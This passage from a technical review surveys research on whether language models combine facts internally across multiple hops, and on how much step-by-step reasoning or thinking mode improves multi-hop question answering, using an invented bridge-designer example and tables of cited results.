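These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states, partly through attention, which draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model produces the next token. When answering directly, the model therefore has to complete both hops in one pass through the layers.

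*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLaMA-2 models carry out both hops internally. For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the first hop is to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity), and the second is to identify his mother. Across the prompts, naming the relevant item, such as "Superstition", instead of another strengthened the internal signal for the bridge entity in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. Strengthening that signal directly moved the output closer to the model's answer about the bridge entity itself, such as who Stevie Wonder's mother is, in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

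A model may start the second hop too late, after the layers that store the second fact have already run. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into a different prompt that made the model describe what the state encoded. The description named the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly when the state came from an early layer. The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared at the end of the original prompt in later layers. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't.

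To test this, Biran and colleagues moved a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the network continue from there. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. That is good evidence that the network often held the necessary information but had no suitable layers left to use it. The percentages are probably too high, though, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has nearly 500 pairs, so some successes may be luck. The bridge entity also wasn't always late in failed cases. In two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier on average in those cases than in correct ones.

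Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a reason why later layers cannot complete the second hop. They trained a small transformer on invented facts, singly and in two-hop combinations. It learned to answer new combinations when the second fact had been part of a two-hop example in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance when it had seen that fact only on its own. According to the researchers, the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on, not to look up the fact. When they made the upper and lower halves of the network share parameters and ran the text through twice, accuracy on the combinations that had failed rose to between 84% and 97%.

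Timing cannot be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model still could not combine the facts when they stored the first-hop facts in lower layers and the second-hop facts in higher ones, so that every chain was in the right order.

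Balesni and colleagues speculate that in latent reasoning, the result of the first lookup exists only internally and may be in the wrong form for the second. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce Hay as an output, but from "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to Hay as an input. Work by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. In their ordinary network, the internal version of a bridge entity had a similarity of about 0 to its input version, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the network that ran the text through twice, the similarity was 0.81.

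Some correct answers may not pass through the bridge entity. When Llama 3 8B answered four-hop questions correctly, Liu and colleagues could read the final answer from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only from layer 5.6. They did not see this reversal on two-hop questions. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found two-hop tasks, such as giving the birth year of a film's director, in which a model answered correctly with no detectable sign of the director. The model may have linked the film directly to the year. However, these methods can miss information they are not designed to decode, so failing to detect the director does not prove that the model skipped that step.

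### How far recent models get without written steps

Latent reasoning has improved a lot since GPT-4. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, from memory. Greenblatt combined largely unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers, and chose questions for which always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

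| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The count contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before answering.

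The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be turned off. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's reply and marked the answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning. He estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. The table predates the current generation of models, which may well do better.

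Missing knowledge does not explain the failures. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% of two-hop questions correctly.

Models struggle mainly when one lookup depends on the result of another. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. A network can look up both numbers at the same time, but it cannot look up the element until it has the sum.

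### Recalled facts and supplied facts

Models combine facts much better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop with every possible entry, such as the winner of the physics Nobel Prize for each year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model, without writing any steps, answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This is close to a best case because the model only had to match identical strings, while ordinary passages may refer to the same person in different ways.

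Balesni and colleagues found the same contrast with invented facts. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the two facts of each chain from separate documents. The models could recall each fact and answered well when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Llama 3 8B answered some questions directly when both facts were in the same training document, or in the prompt among facts from ten other chains. It also reached about 20% accuracy when it had learned the first fact in the experiment and already knew the second from its original training.

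*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) supports the negative result for recalled facts. The study uses facts about 100,000 people and includes questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" It reports that, for a held-out group of people, models rarely answered correctly in most settings, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

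Balesni and colleagues suggest that supplied facts are easier because the network does not have to retrieve them from its parameters. In the Orlin example, passages A and B both contain the name Marta Voss, so the network can use attention to match the two occurrences. To recall the chain instead, it would have to produce the name internally and then use it to retrieve another fact.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out how a small three-layer transformer does this matching. Applied to the Orlin question, with each passage reduced to a pair of names, the steps are:

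1. In the first layer, each name picks up the name it is paired with. "Marta Voss" in passage A now carries a record of "Orlin Bridge", and "Telmark" in passage B carries a record of "Marta Voss".
2. In the second layer, "Orlin Bridge" in the question finds the name that carries its record, and copies "Marta Voss".
3. In the third layer, the question uses "Marta Voss" to find the name that carries that record, which is "Telmark".

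Each additional hop needs another layer, so a chain of k hops needs k + 1 layers. A large model has dozens of layers, so it should have room for several such hops.

Older models did not use their layers this way reliably. Llama-2-7B could follow a single chain in the prompt, but adding a second, unrelated chain halved the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is what guessing between the two endpoints would produce. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain, it usually answered correctly even with four. The original failure therefore came from what the model had learned, not from a limit of its architecture. Opus 4.5 had no such difficulty with Greenblatt's tables, where almost every row was a distractor.

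When a question comes with passages, the passages supply most of the facts needed to answer it, so poor results on recalled facts make written steps seem more necessary for these questions than they are. Those results are more relevant when the passages leave out a fact that the model has to remember, such as which of two towns is further north.

### What a written bridge entity changes

Suppose a model writes "Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge" before it answers. It can then use her name to find passage B, which the wording of the question doesn't point to. That leaves a one-hop question: where was Marta Voss born?

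After writing the name, the model also processes it as input from the first layer, so the second hop can use every layer again, and the name is in the form in which the model learned facts about people. Back-patching has a similar effect but requires a researcher to choose the layers, which writing out steps does not.

A longer trace also allows more steps in sequence. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only roughly the problems that a fixed-depth circuit can, and that writing out steps extends this range. They doubt that the limit matters much in practice for models with more than a hundred layers. For two or three hops, the lookup and the change of form probably matter more.

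Filler tokens help to separate these effects. They add computation but are the same for every question, so the model cannot use them to write down "Marta Voss" and read it back. Filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions, so part of the benefit of a long trace may come from the extra computation rather than its content. But no model with filler came close to the 96.8% that Opus 4.5 reached with reasoning.

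A written mistake also goes back through the network as input. If the model wrongly writes "Piet Kran designed the Orlin Bridge", it then takes Kran's birthplace from passage D and answers "Sundby", so the second hop is correct but for the wrong person. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) cites earlier evidence that bad intermediate steps can make accuracy worse than direct answering.

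### How errors build up

If each hop is correct with probability p, and the hops are independent, a chain of k hops is correct with probability pᵏ. Small differences in p matter a lot in long chains:

| Accuracy per hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

By the same formula, written steps beat direct answering when pᵏ is higher than the accuracy of direct answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly without written steps, so written steps would need to be right more than 77% of the time per hop to do better (0.77² ≈ 0.60). On three-hop questions, its direct accuracy was 34%, which lowers the threshold to 70% per hop. The threshold falls because the third hop reduced direct accuracy more than it would reduce the accuracy of written steps that are right 77% of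 the time per hop.

Hops are not independent in practice, because some questions are hard at every hop and others are easy at every hop. For the same average accuracy, this raises the share of chains the model completes. For example, if per-hop accuracy is 100% on half the questions and 80% on the other half, the average is 90%, but the model completes about 70% of four-hop chains instead of 66%. A model may also notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects half of them before moving on, per-hop accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and four-hop accuracy rises from 66% to 81%. A wrong bridge entity can also lead to the right answer by luck, such as when the wrong designer was born in the same town as the right one.

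Compounding errors across hops do not explain why direct answering fails. At 99.7% accuracy per hop, a four-hop chain would be correct 98.8% of the time. Opus 4.5 scored above 95% on Greenblatt's four-hop questions when it could reason, but at or near chance when it could not.

### A theory of when steps help

Wang and colleagues ask instead how many solved examples a model needs in its prompt. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states, which here stand for intermediate answers. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the rule for that step. Each step has a matrix of these probabilities, with one row for each current state. Multiplying the matrices gives a composed matrix, which contains the probability of reaching each final state from each starting state. The correct answer is the most probable final state.

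All the examples use the same sequence of rules. Each example shows only the start and end states for direct answering, but also every state in between for written steps. The theoretical model counts how often each state follows another and predicts the most frequent next state. It needs more examples if some states are rare or if the margin between the two most probable next states is small. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed.

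The theory gives three bounds on how many examples are enough, each up to a constant factor:

| Method | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | log(k/δ) / (μ Δ_Q²) |
| Written steps, same rule each time | [1/(T π Δ_P² r) + 1/(T π² r²)] × log(k/δ) |
| Written steps, different rules | log(Tk/δ) / (q Δ²) |

Here k is the number of states, T is the number of steps and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Δ_Q is the smallest margin in the composed matrix, Δ_P is the smallest in the repeated step, and Δ is the smallest in any of the different steps. The probability of the rarest state is μ at the start, π in the long run, and q at any point before the final state. The correction r is close to 1 for long chains, and lower if the starting states are unrepresentative and the chain is slow to leave them.

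Writing out steps helps most when every step follows the same rule, because an example with T steps then shows that rule T times. With four steps, about a quarter as many examples are enough. The margin is also usually larger for a single step than for the whole chain. Suppose there are two states, and each step keeps the current state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for one step, but only 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 after four. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so this difference alone means that learning from written steps takes about 21 times fewer examples.

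When the steps follow different rules, each example shows each rule only once, so the benefit of repetition disappears. Wang and colleagues use two pairs of matrices to show that writing out the steps may then help or hurt.

In one pair of steps, the first step has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), and the second has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). From the second state, the probability of ending in the first is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for the second. The margin is 0.28, the smallest in the composed matrix. The smallest margin in either step alone is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so direct answering has the advantage.

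In the other pair, both rows of the first step are (0.8, 0.2), and the second step has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). From either starting state, the chain ends in the first state with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The composed margin is 0.24, while the smallest margin in a single step is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Margins are only part of the bound, because rare states also take more examples to observe. If both starting states are equally likely, the bounds without their logarithms are:

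| Pair | Composed margin | Smallest step margin | Direct answering | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | 0.2 | 26 | 71 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.4 | 35 | 31 |

Writing out the steps has only a slight advantage even in the second pair, because one intermediate state occurs only 20% of the time. The extra T inside the logarithm could cancel that advantage. The bounds also give a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a smaller bound does not prove that a method needs fewer examples.

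Experiments with language models are consistent with the main prediction. In one, Wang and colleagues asked models to name the city of a given rank in a state of a given rank, with each ranking based on population or area. The prompt included 2 to 10 solved examples. Writing out the steps improved accuracy in every condition, but it helped more when both rankings used the same criterion. Tests with invented rules and with modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) showed the same pattern.

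Most multi-hop questions combine different relations. The Orlin question goes from a bridge to its designer and then to the designer's birthplace, so the theory gives no reason to expect a saving from repetition. The theory better fits questions that require applying one relation repeatedly, such as finding a company's owner, then that owner's owner, and so on.

A bigger difference is that the theory is about learning uncertain rules from solved examples. Someone who asks about the Orlin Bridge usually supplies passages but no solved examples, and the model already understands what "born in" means. It needs to find passage B, and the theory does not model searching a text. For such questions, the ability to look up a written name is a stronger reason to expect writing out steps to help than the Markov-chain bounds are.

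## How much does step-by-step reasoning raise accuracy, and on which questions?

The best way to measure how much written steps raise accuracy is to give a model the same questions twice, once with steps and once without. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected such comparisons from other papers and ran many of their own. They found large gains in mathematics and logic, but very small ones elsewhere.

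### Mathematics and logic gain most

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, spread across 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, including multi-hop questions, models averaged 56.1 with direct answering and 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting.

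Their own tests covered 14 models and 20 datasets, and the pattern was similar:

| Type of task | Direct answers | Written steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning, including MuSiQue | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Even on knowledge questions, the gain from step-by-step reasoning came largely from mathematics. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

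The researchers separated planning from execution to find out why steps help with such problems. The model first translated a problem into a short program or a set of logical statements. It then answered at once, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to an interpreter or a logic solver. Having the plan accounted for little of the gain, most of which came from working through it. The external tools usually executed plans better than the model did. Written steps therefore seem to help the model mainly by keeping a record of intermediate results. The Orlin question has only one intermediate result, the name Marta Voss, and requires no calculation, so if this explanation is right, step-by-step reasoning should help little with it.

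Step-by-step reasoning also did not raise average accuracy on MuSiQue. The 14 models averaged 63.5% with direct answers and 62.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Six improved and eight got worse. Most of the average loss comes from Qwen 2 72B, which fell by 12.7 points. Without it, the difference is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference, so differences in wording should not have lowered either method's score much.

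### Prompted steps on long texts

In *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported that step-by-step reasoning helps on most tasks with long texts. They gave seven models 449 multiple-choice questions, each with 10,000 to 128,000 tokens of text. The questions about real documents came from LongBench v2. The synthetic questions required the model either to find a single planted fact or to find and combine three facts.

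To answer step by step, a model first read the text and wrote its reasoning. A second prompt then gave it the question, the options and its reasoning, but not the text, so when it chose an answer it could not use any evidence missing from its reasoning.

| Task | Questions | Average gain from steps |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about several documents | 90 | +5.4 |
| Questions about one document | 126 | +2.1 |
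| Synthetic tasks | 192 | +2.2 |
| Learning a task from many examples in the prompt | 41 | +0.3 |

The 5.4-point gain on multi-document questions is the most relevant here, but it is uncertain. With 90 questions, it amounts to about five more correct answers per model. Writing steps could, for example, change the outcome on 20 questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The standard deviation of the net change would then be √20, or about 4.5 questions, so one model could easily gain five by luck. Averaging over seven models makes luck a less likely explanation, but they all answered the same 90 questions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

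The two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, did not gain consistently. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models write reasoning that is too poor to help. For the five larger models, the gain was bigger on longer texts:

| Questions | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 96,000 | Over 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | +2.0 | +6.2 | +5.8 |
| One document only | +3.1 | +4.6 | +5.4 |

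The mix of tasks may differ between lengths, so the second row holds the type of task fixed. The gain still grows with length, though by only 2.3 points. The paper has no such breakdown for questions about several documents.

Step-by-step reasoning did not raise accuracy, and sometimes lowered it, when the model only had to find one planted fact. Most models already scored close to 100% on this task when they answered directly, so reasoning in steps could hardly improve the result but could still introduce mistakes.

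### Many attempts at the same question

A model that writes steps also does more computation, which could raise its accuracy even if the steps themselves were useless. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by letting the direct method answer several times. Zhu and colleagues ran a test close to this on MuSiQue, sampling up to 100 answers per question and taking the most common one. Voting helped more when the samples included steps, and voting over direct answers did not reach the same accuracy. Extra attempts therefore don't explain the whole advantage, although a sample with steps still uses more computation than a direct answer.

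Choosing the best of the sampled answers, which requires knowing the correct one, gave a much higher score than voting. The models could often reach the right answer but did not do so reliably, and Zhu and colleagues cited this gap as the reason for training models on their better traces. But the gap exaggerates what the models can do. A model that is right on only 5% of its attempts at a question has an over 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of being right at least once in 100 attempts, and some of those successes will be lucky guesses.

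### Do the two studies conflict?

Step-by-step reasoning made no difference on MuSiQue in the study by Sprague and colleagues, but it added 5.4 points on questions about several documents in the other study. Input length probably explains much of this gap. Two of the models that Sprague and colleagues tested accepted only about 4,000 tokens, so their MuSiQue prompts must have been short, while the documents in the other study averaged 48,000 tokens.

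Four large models appear in both studies, possibly in different releases, which allows a rough check. The table shows how many points each model gained from writing steps. The last three columns include all the tasks that Zhu and colleagues used.

| Model | MuSiQue | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 96,000 | Over 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.8 | +2.0 | +9.9 | +9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5 | +3.5 | +9.3 | +1.6 |
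| GPT-4o | +3.4 | −0.5 | +5.5 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | +3.1 | +4.0 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Average | +1.2 | +2.3 | +6.5 | +5.6 |

On shorter texts, step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by at most one or two points in these studies, a difference that could be noise. The larger gains appear only on texts longer than any that Sprague and colleagues used for MuSiQue, so the results are compatible. But the claim that step-by-step reasoning helps only with mathematics and logic is too broad, because it also seems to help models find evidence in long texts, even when the question involves no calculation.

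Results for individual models vary too much to support a firm conclusion about any of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gained 9.3 points on medium texts but only 1.6 on the longest.

### Thinking mode when facts come from memory

All of these models wrote steps in response to a prompt. A reasoning model's thinking mode could raise accuracy more than prompting does, because its training rewarded reasoning traces that end in correct answers.

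You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective*, tested four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. One question asks in which year a certain Russian scientist died, and identifies him as a winner of the physics Nobel Prize in the year Putin first became president. The models received no passages. In one test they answered each sub-question separately, with the correct answer to the previous one filled in. In the other they answered the whole question. The table shows how many points thinking added:

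| Model | Three hops, separate | Three hops, whole | Six hops, separate | Six hops, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.6 | +5.5 | +7.2 | +18.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.8 | +6.4 | +5.0 | +14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.8 | +28.2 | +7.7 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.0 | +11.7 | +2.7 | +10.4 |
| Average | +3.3 | +13.0 | +5.6 | +16.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on whole questions three or four times as much as on their parts. It improved recall a little, but mostly it helped the models connect facts they could already recall, as we would expect from the compositionality gap.

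By contrast, prompting four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to reason step by step added only about one to three points on average. This may understate the value of step-by-step reasoning. You et al. describe these models as relying on short chains of thought, so some of the "direct" replies used as the baseline may also have contained steps.

Users who supply documents would probably see smaller gains than these, because models combine facts from a text much better than facts from memory.

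### Thinking mode with the evidence in the text

In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested thinking mode on synthetic stories in which the facts keep changing. The text grows to 128,000 tokens in blocks of 2,000, and the model answers the same questions after each block. Each cell below gives accuracy averaged over all blocks, first without thinking and then with it.

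| Question type | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 24.6% → 37.3% | 30.0% → 42.4% | 29.8% → 51.0% |
| Comparison | 48.3% → 53.9% | 53.1% → 69.6% | 50.2% → 71.7% |
| Counting | 34.8% → 37.7% | 42.6% → 53.9% | 45.8% → 57.5% |
| Tracking one changing fact | 27.1% → 43.8% | 54.4% → 58.7% | 52.4% → 55.3% |

Thinking raised accuracy on bridge questions by 12 to 21 points, far more than prompting for steps did on MuSiQue. It helped the two Gemini models least on questions about only the latest state of one fact, which require combining less evidence. Even with thinking, bridge questions remained the hardest type for all three models.

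Part of the gain may be specific to this task, because the model has to find the relevant facts and also work out which of them are still true. A question about the Orlin Bridge would not require that second step, since Voss's birthplace stays the same throughout the text.

Reasoning training also helps when the answer is in a single document. In *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, Wang, Li and Zeng (2025) mixed one document containing the answer with up to 79 similar ones. They compared ordinary models with "distilled" versions, which DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The first three numeric columns show exact-match scores averaged over texts of 10 to 80 documents. The last two show the distilled model's lead over direct answering.

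| Base model | Direct | Prompted steps | Distilled | Lead, 10 documents | Lead, 80 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 32.7% | 55.4% | +8.0 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.1% | 59.1% | 64.7% | +2.4 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.9% | 60.9% | 68.4% | −0.2 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 0.0 | +4.8 |

For the three larger models, the lead grew with the number of documents. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the gain from prompted steps grew with length. Prompting the ordinary models to write steps lowered the score in three of the four cases. Because the score is based on exact match, some of that loss may come from differences in wording, especially for Llama 3.1 8B.

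Distillation changes a model's parameters, so this comparison does not strictly isolate the effect of reasoning. However, greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the improvement, because three of the four distilled models scored lower than their base models when given no documents. The results show that trained reasoning helps models find evidence in a long text. They don't show whether it helps models combine evidence, because every question needed only one hop.

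### Comparisons from 2026

Few published comparisons cover the strongest current models, partly because users can't turn reasoning off in some of them. Most of the 2026 results come from smaller open models.

*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested models that read documents as page images. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in five of six set-ups, and the sixth gain, of 2 points, was too small to distinguish from zero. An open model with four billion parameters gained 5.2 points when it received the whole document and 4.1 when a search program had already picked out the most relevant pages. For an open model with nine billion parameters, the gains were 6.4 and 2.0 points. The paper suggests that reasoning helps more with longer inputs because there is more to search, which fits the earlier results on length.

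Step-by-step reasoning helps far more when a model has to count records than when it has to find one. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on finding the record at a given position in a long list and on counting the records in a category, with 300 inputs for each task.

| Task | Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record by position | Qwen | 13.0% | 97.7% |
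| Find a record by position | Gemma | 26.3% | 78.0% |
| Count a category | Qwen | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count a category | Gemma | 30.3% | 61.7% |

The two modes also had different instructions and output limits, but these are unlikely to explain differences this large. Aggregation questions, such as how many structures in a region had designers born in Telmark, resemble the counting task. They combine multi-hop lookup with the kind of bookkeeping where Sprague and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped most.

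When a model has to search for its evidence, the benefit of thinking depends on how it searches. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B's thinking and non-thinking modes on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and the small Bamboogle dataset. The figures are averages of the four exact-match scores.

| How the model gets its evidence | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
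| From memory only | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| One search before answering | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| Alternating searches and written steps (IRCoT) | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| Searching during its reasoning (Search-o1) | 19.6% | 25.8% |
| Searching after training to do so (Search-R1) | 41.0% | 39.9% |

With only one search, thinking added less than two points. A likely reason is that a single search tends to miss passages like B, and the model can't make up for a missing passage by reasoning. The gains were larger when the model could search repeatedly and use what it had found in the next query. But those gains depend heavily on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without it, the gains for IRCoT and Search-o1 shrink to about three points.

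After reinforcement learning had taught the model to search, thinking no longer helped. The larger Qwen3-8B also scored about two points lower with thinking after this training. The paper reports that models trained with thinking searched less and spent more of their output on reasoning. Doubling the limit on reasoning did not help, because the models used up the extra space. Training had apparently taught the non-thinking model to complete the hops through its searches, so a long reasoning trace added less. That model was not strictly answering directly, since each new query can state the result of the previous hop.

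A small gain can also mean that a test is too easy. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B reproduced every link of the reference chain in 96.1% of 2,417 examples without thinking and in 97.6% with it. The gain is only 1.5 points, but it removes over a third of the errors. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking made no difference for Gemma4-31B on character-level tasks that models had nearly solved.

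### Unnecessary hops

Longer reasoning can also contain more digressions. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, gave six reasoning models 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. After discarding questions whose passages lacked the answer, they sorted 1,080 replies by hand into seven categories. The examples apply these categories to the Orlin question.

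| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Passage A, then B |
| Right number of hops, some wrong | Passage A, then D |
| Too few hops, all correct | Stops at passage A and answers "Marta Voss" |
| Too few hops, some wrong | Reads only passage C and answers "Piet Kran" |
| Extra hops after the chain is complete | Passages A and B, then D |
| Extra hops before or during the chain | Passages C and D, then A and B |
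| Misread question | Looks for the location of the bridge |

Extra hops were the most persistent problem across models and datasets. They did more harm before or during the chain than after it, as one would expect, since a model that has already found the answer can still give it after an extra hop. On four-hop questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made early extra hops in 45% of its replies, and a small distilled Qwen model did so in 73%.

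The researchers also marked replies as overthinking if they included unnecessary details or checked the same thing more than twice:

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 53.3% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 19.1% | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 41.2% | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
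| Distilled Qwen 7B | 26.5% | 41.3% | 61.7% |

Yadav and colleagues found that many wrong answers came with overthinking. Their data do not establish their conclusion that overthinking causes errors, because a hard question could make a model both write more and answer wrongly, and the study has no runs with less reasoning for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 also answered most MuSiQue questions correctly despite overthinking more than half of them, so overthinking is often harmless. The study's definition of overthinking also counts repeated checking as a fault even when it catches a mistake.

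### Does longer reasoning cause mistakes?

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reasoned. In their simplest task, models must count two things mentioned in the prompt, such as an apple and an orange, so the answer is always two. The researchers inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question, using either statements about probability or pieces of Python code. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

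Two experiments measured the effect of reasoning length. In the first, the model was told how much to reason, from not at all to several thousand tokens. In the second, the model chose how much to reason, and the shortest of five sampled replies to each question were compared with the longest. Because every question contributes to both groups, differences in question difficulty cannot explain a difference between them. But a reply may still be long because the model has already made a mistake and is trying to recover. The first experiment therefore provides better evidence that reasoning itself causes errors.

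Claude Opus 4 became less accurate in both tests as its reasoning grew longer. When the prompt included statements about probability, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the prompt included Python code and the reasoning length was assigned, accuracy fell to about 80%. The reasoning traces mention the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

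Other models behaved differently. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest, but it did not decline when the researchers assigned the length. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable, and its accuracy on the Python version rose with more assigned reasoning. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic problems, including a set with irrelevant sentences added. Longer reasoning hurts some models on some tasks, and these questions are so easy that reasoning can hardly raise accuracy.

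Misleading text may have a similar effect on multi-hop questions, which are harder. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading text to eleven datasets. On MuSiQue, misleading text written for each question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.3% to 37.4%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 80.0% to 67.2%. Across the noisy tests, accuracy declined as traces grew longer. As with overthinking, the longer traces may not have caused the errors, since misleading text could independently cause both. Newer models may also be more resistant to misleading text, as they were to the plausible distractors of Bhuiya and colleagues.

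A model can also reason correctly and then misread the text. *RecaLLM* (2026) gave models a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. In a harder version, the model first had to work out which key it needed. To rule out mistakes in that reasoning, the researchers inserted the correct key into the model's reply just before the value. On short lists, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right value only 40.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% when the question named the key. The equivalent error on the Orlin question would be to write "Marta Voss was born in" and then copy the wrong town. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and a stronger model might make this mistake less often.

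### Size of the effect by question type

The figures below are differences in percentage points. They come from different models and scoring methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

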